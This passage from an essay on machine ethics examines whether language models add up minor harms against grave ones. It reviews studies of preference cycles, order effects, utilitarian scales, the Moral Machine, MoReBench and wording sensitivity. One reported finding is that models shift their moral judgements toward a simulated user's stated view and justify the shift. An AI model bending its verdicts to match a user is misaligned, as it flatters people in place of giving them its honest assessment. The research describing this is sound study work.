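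Limited aggregation predicts that some preferences will form a cycle. When Mazeika and colleagues sampled groups of three outcomes, the chance of a cycle fell below one per cent in the largest models. This is weak evidence against limited aggregation, because their list of 500 outcomes includes such different things as receiving a kayak, a government shutdown and the discovery of a new species. Three outcomes drawn at random from that list will seldom resemble the three boats, where the cycle depends on the numbers of people involved.

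### Averages that hide a change of mind

When GPT-4o had no firm preference between two outcomes, it tended to answer "A" regardless of which outcome had that label, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet tended to answer "B". Mazeika and colleagues interpret this as a way of expressing indifference when the prompt allows only two answers. They averaged over both orders of the outcomes, which turns "always A" into an even split, and found that the fitted utilities then predicted the remaining choices much better. If their interpretation is right, a model that always answered "A" in the sore-throat case would be giving Kamm's verdict that neither group has priority.

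Averaging can also produce a ranking that the model never showed. Each figure in the invented example below is the probability that a model judges the first wrong to be worse than the second.

| Order of presentation | A worse than B | B worse than C | A worse than C | Resulting ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.40 | Circle: A over B, B over C, C over A |
| Reversed | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.90 | Circle: B over A, A over C, C over B |
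| Average of the two | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.65 | A, then B, then C |

Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do large language models rank moral values?*, found something similar in practice. They gave five models, among them GPT-5.2, Llama 4 and Grok, pairs of short descriptions of wrongdoing and asked which was morally worse. Each wrong violated one of seven principles, such as fairness, loyalty or not physically harming people. They used six levels of severity and presented the pairs in both orders, which made twelve sets of choices for each model and sixty in all.

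In 36 of the 60 sets, the choices fitted a single ranking of the principles. The model followed its ranking decisively, with a probability of at least 0.9 on every pair, in only eight. GPT-5.2 did best, with choices that fitted a ranking in ten of its 12 sets and followed it decisively in six. Reversing the order changed the ranking, or the way the choices departed from it, in 26 of 30 comparisons. In one of these, physical harm went from the worst of Grok's seven wrongs to the second least bad.

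When Wasson and colleagues averaged all twelve sets for each model, four of the five models had a consistent ranking, with physical harm as the worst wrong and disloyalty as the least bad. This ranking closely resembled the one most people gave in an earlier study, but it matched none of the rankings in the individual sets.

Mazeika and colleagues would average these answers, while Wasson and colleagues object to averaging before testing for a ranking. Who is right depends on what the model does when the order changes. If it answers "A" to close calls and keeps its preferences on the rest, averaging removes a bias toward the label. But if its preference between two wrongs really reverses, the average describes a stable preference that the model doesn't have. Anyone running the forty choices would need to report the results for each order separately before combining them.

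The two studies disagree less than it seems about how often verdicts are circular. Seven principles make 35 groups of three, and one circular group makes a consistent ranking impossible. If one per cent of groups were circular, independently of one another, about 30 per cent of the sets would contain at least one. Wasson and colleagues found that 40 per cent of sets had no consistent ranking. They took each answer from the model's probabilities for the first word of its reply, before any reasoning, and note that models that reason at length sometimes reach different conclusions.

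These circles are not evidence for limited aggregation. That view predicts circles for particular crowd sizes, whichever option comes first on the page. Wasson and colleagues did not vary the number of victims, and many of their results changed with the order of the options.

### Harming one person to save several

A larger body of research asks whether models would harm one person to save more. In the standard trolley case, someone can divert a trolley so that it kills one person instead of five. Every harm in the case is a death, and nearly everyone in the debate about aggregation agrees that there is more reason to save five people than one. People disagree about whether an agent may cause the one death, and they can take either side whether or not they think enough headaches could outweigh a death.

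| | Enough headaches outweigh a death | No number of headaches outweighs a death |
|---|---|---|
| May kill one to save five | Act utilitarian | Limited aggregationist who permits killing for a much greater good |
| May not kill one to save five | Full aggregationist who thinks killing is worse than letting die | Limited aggregationist with the same view of killing |

Marraffini and colleagues gave fifteen models the Oxford Utilitarianism Scale, nine statements rated from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). Five measure impartial beneficence, the view that we should do as much good as possible for everyone, even when that requires personal sacrifice. Four measure instrumental harm, the willingness to harm some people for a greater good. One of these four is that innocent people must sometimes die as collateral damage if more people are saved overall.

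| | Impartial beneficence | Instrumental harm |
|---|---|---|
| General public | 3.65 | 3.31 |
| GPT-4 (June 2023 version) | 3.64 | 2.04 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 3.13 | 2.97 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 3.15 | 1.53 |
| Llama 3 70B | 4.01 | 2.02 |
| Gemma 1.1 7B | 6.14 | 2.42 |

Marraffini and colleagues tested models that are now old and concluded that most of them strongly reject instrumental harm and strongly endorse impartial beneficence. Models of every size rejected harm, but much of the support for beneficence came from small models. GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro scored no higher on beneficence than the public.

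A low score for instrumental harm does not show whether a model accepts aggregation. A full aggregationist who thinks killing is especially wrong would also score low, and so would a model trained to avoid endorsing violence. A high score for beneficence is little more informative. According to one statement on that scale, it is wrong to keep money one does not need when it could do other people a great deal of good. A non-aggregationist can accept this, because a single person in great need has a stronger claim to the money than an owner who will not miss it.

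Keshmirian, Baltaji and colleagues (2025), in *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One*, tested whether discussion makes GPT-4.1 and five open-weight models, including Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3-32B, more willing to accept such harm. Each model rated the acceptability of an action from 1 to 7, first alone and then in a conversation with one or two copies of itself. The copies discussed the dilemma for up to six rounds, trying to agree, and then each reflected on it privately.

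In dilemmas involving direct personal harm, such as pushing someone to his death to save five people, the groups rated harmful actions as more acceptable than models did alone. The odds of a rating above any given point on the scale were about 1.8 times as high in a group as alone. For GPT-4.1, the increase was significant only in groups of three. In impersonal dilemmas, such as flipping a switch that kills one person, discussion made no significant difference.

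If the groups had become more inclined to add up lives, the change should have appeared in both kinds of dilemma, because the numbers are similar. The models may already have accepted most of the impersonal harms, leaving little room for change, but Keshmirian and colleagues found more direct evidence about the cause. Their questionnaire separates sensitivity to consequences, sensitivity to moral rules and a preference for inaction. Earlier research had found that human groups become more utilitarian because they respond more strongly to consequences. The models instead tended to respond less to moral rules or to become more impartial between strangers and people they knew. A weaker response to the rule against killing has no bearing on whether a billion headaches outweigh a death.

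Keshmirian's result suggests that several copies of a model that confer before advising a hospital may give a different verdict from a single copy. Anyone running the forty choices should therefore test the arrangement that the hospital will use.

The Moral Machine experiment varied the number of victims more directly. It collected 40 million decisions from people in 233 countries about whom a self-driving car should spare in an unavoidable crash. In *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models*, Takemoto (2026) gave similar dilemmas to 75 configurations of language models, generating 10,000 scenarios that varied nine factors, including the number of potential victims, their age and sex, whether they were people or pets, and whether pedestrians were crossing legally.

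Takemoto estimated how much a change in each of nine factors altered the probability that a model would spare a group, with the other factors held constant. He then compared each model's nine estimates with those for human respondents. The distance between the two sets fell by about 21 per cent for each tenfold increase in the number of parameters, the adjustable values that a model learns in training. Models that reason at length before answering were even closer to people, especially the smaller ones.

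This overall distance is weak evidence about aggregation. A model could move closer to human preferences by favoring children more strongly, while its response to the number of victims stayed the same. The experiment includes no minor harms such as headaches, so even a strong response to numbers would show only that the model favors saving more lives over fewer, which supporters of all three positions can accept.

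### Reasoning under a named theory

*MoReBench*, discussed earlier for its tests of how models weigh considerations, has a companion set of 150 scenarios, MoReBench-Theory. Each scenario asks a model to reason according to one of five moral theories, including act utilitarianism, which adds up harms across people, and Scanlon's contractualism in its original form, which does not. Experts in moral philosophy wrote criteria for good reasoning under each theory, and another model, GPT-oss-120b, judged which criteria each answer met.

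The researchers scored the final responses of fourteen models from 2025 and their thinking traces, the intermediate reasoning a model writes before it answers.

| | Contractualism, traces | Contractualism, responses | Act utilitarianism, traces | Act utilitarianism, responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 14 models | 62.6 | 73.1 | 64.8 | 76.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 41.3 | 72.6 | 33.3 | 75.5 |
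| Qwen3-235B | 72.0 | 75.5 | 79.0 | 81.8 |

On average, the models scored slightly higher under act utilitarianism than under contractualism, by 2.2 points in the traces and 2.9 in the responses. In the benchmark's statistical tests, act utilitarianism was ahead of virtue ethics and of contractarianism, a theory that bases morality on bargains between self-interested people, but no significant lead over contractualism was reported. Gemini 2.5 Pro's low trace scores may be partly due to incomplete traces, because developers of closed models tend to publish a summary of the reasoning instead of the full text.

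These scores measure how well a model can argue from a theory it is given. A philosophy student may write excellent utilitarian and contractualist essays on Jones and still think that he should be freed. The benchmark therefore does not measure what Qwen3-235B would advise the rescuers if nobody mentioned a theory.

The scoring is itself additive. Experts gave each criterion a weight from −3 (critically detrimental) to +3 (critically important), and the score is the sum of the weighted results. An answer that meets three slightly important criteria and misses one critical one gets the same score as an answer that meets the critical one and misses the other three. This is a reasonable simplification for marking essays, but a contractualist answer could omit the theory's central idea on this question, that complaints may not be combined, and recover the points elsewhere.

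Another experiment in *MoReBench* suggests that supplied reasoning can change a model's verdict as well as its style. The researchers recorded a model's choice in a dilemma, replaced its thinking trace with an expert's argument for the opposite action, and asked again. GPT-oss-120b changed its choice about 81 per cent of the time and DeepSeek-R1-0528 about 92 per cent. When the expert's argument supported the original choice, the models changed it about 2 and 10 per cent of the time, respectively. Each dilemma had two defensible answers, so the same models might be harder to persuade on a choice between a death and a headache.

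Testing whether a model follows the additive rule is harder if its verdict changes with the argument that precedes it. If a model would free Jones after a contractualist argument in its trace but wait after a utilitarian one, its verdict depends on which argument it tends to produce unprompted. A researcher would have to let the model write its own reasoning many times and count how often each kind of argument appears.

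### Changing the wording and leaving the numbers alone

Several studies have found that a model's verdict can change even when the crowd and the harm stay the same, whereas the direct test assumes that a change in verdict comes from a change in one of them.

Sauter and Schirmer (2026), in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, rewrote 302 dilemmas in which breaking a moral rule would do some good. Some versions spelled out the benefit with a phrase such as "to prevent greater loss of life", some described suffering vividly, and some replaced strangers with people close to the agent, such as family. The number of people and the basic outcomes stayed the same.

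Nearly all of the 22 models became more likely to choose the action that broke the rule, mostly by five to fifteen percentage points. Phrases about consequences had the largest effect on average, although Claude Sonnet 4.5 was among the models that responded more to the other changes. The order was reversed among 132 people surveyed on twenty of the dilemmas, who shifted by about twelve points when the victims were close to the agent, ten when the suffering was vivid and eight when the benefits were explicit.

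The models that followed rules most firmly in the original versions moved about as much as the others. A shift of ten points can turn a narrow majority of answers into a minority, but a model that chooses one side 95 per cent of the time would still clearly prefer that side. In the transmitter room case, a vivid account of Jones's shocks might raise the number of viewers needed to outweigh his pain, and a sentence about how much the match means to the country might lower it. Researchers should therefore describe a headache and a death in equally plain terms, and keep the description the same as the crowd grows.

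Some changes that should make no moral difference also affect models' verdicts. Tennant and colleagues put 200 dilemmas from *MoReBench* to Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 Pro in 48,000 simulated conversations. Each dilemma came with one reason for an action and one against. The researchers varied the order of the reasons and whether they came in one message or two. In some conversations, the simulated user also said what he thought he should do.

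Reordering the reasons changed the models' judgements in 13 to 22 per cent of cases, depending on the model. Splitting the reasons over two messages changed 10 to 24 per cent. When the user stated a view, the judgements moved towards it by up to 6.5 per cent on average, and the models' justifications shifted too. Irrelevant remarks about the weather had no such effect.

If order mattered as much in the direct test, reversing the options would change the verdict in five to nine of the forty choices. The true figure would probably be lower, because Tennant and colleagues used dilemmas on which reasonable people disagree, and few people hesitate between one death and one headache. The changes would cluster where the model was closest to undecided, which is where the researcher would look for the outweighing number. Suppose a model saves one dying person over a thousand people with broken legs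 when the dying person is listed first, but saves the thousand when the dying person is listed second. Its outweighing number for broken legs is then above a thousand in the first order and below a thousand in the second. The researcher could therefore miss a limited aggregationist's threshold without checking that the model still saved the dying person over a million people, and over a billion, in both orders.
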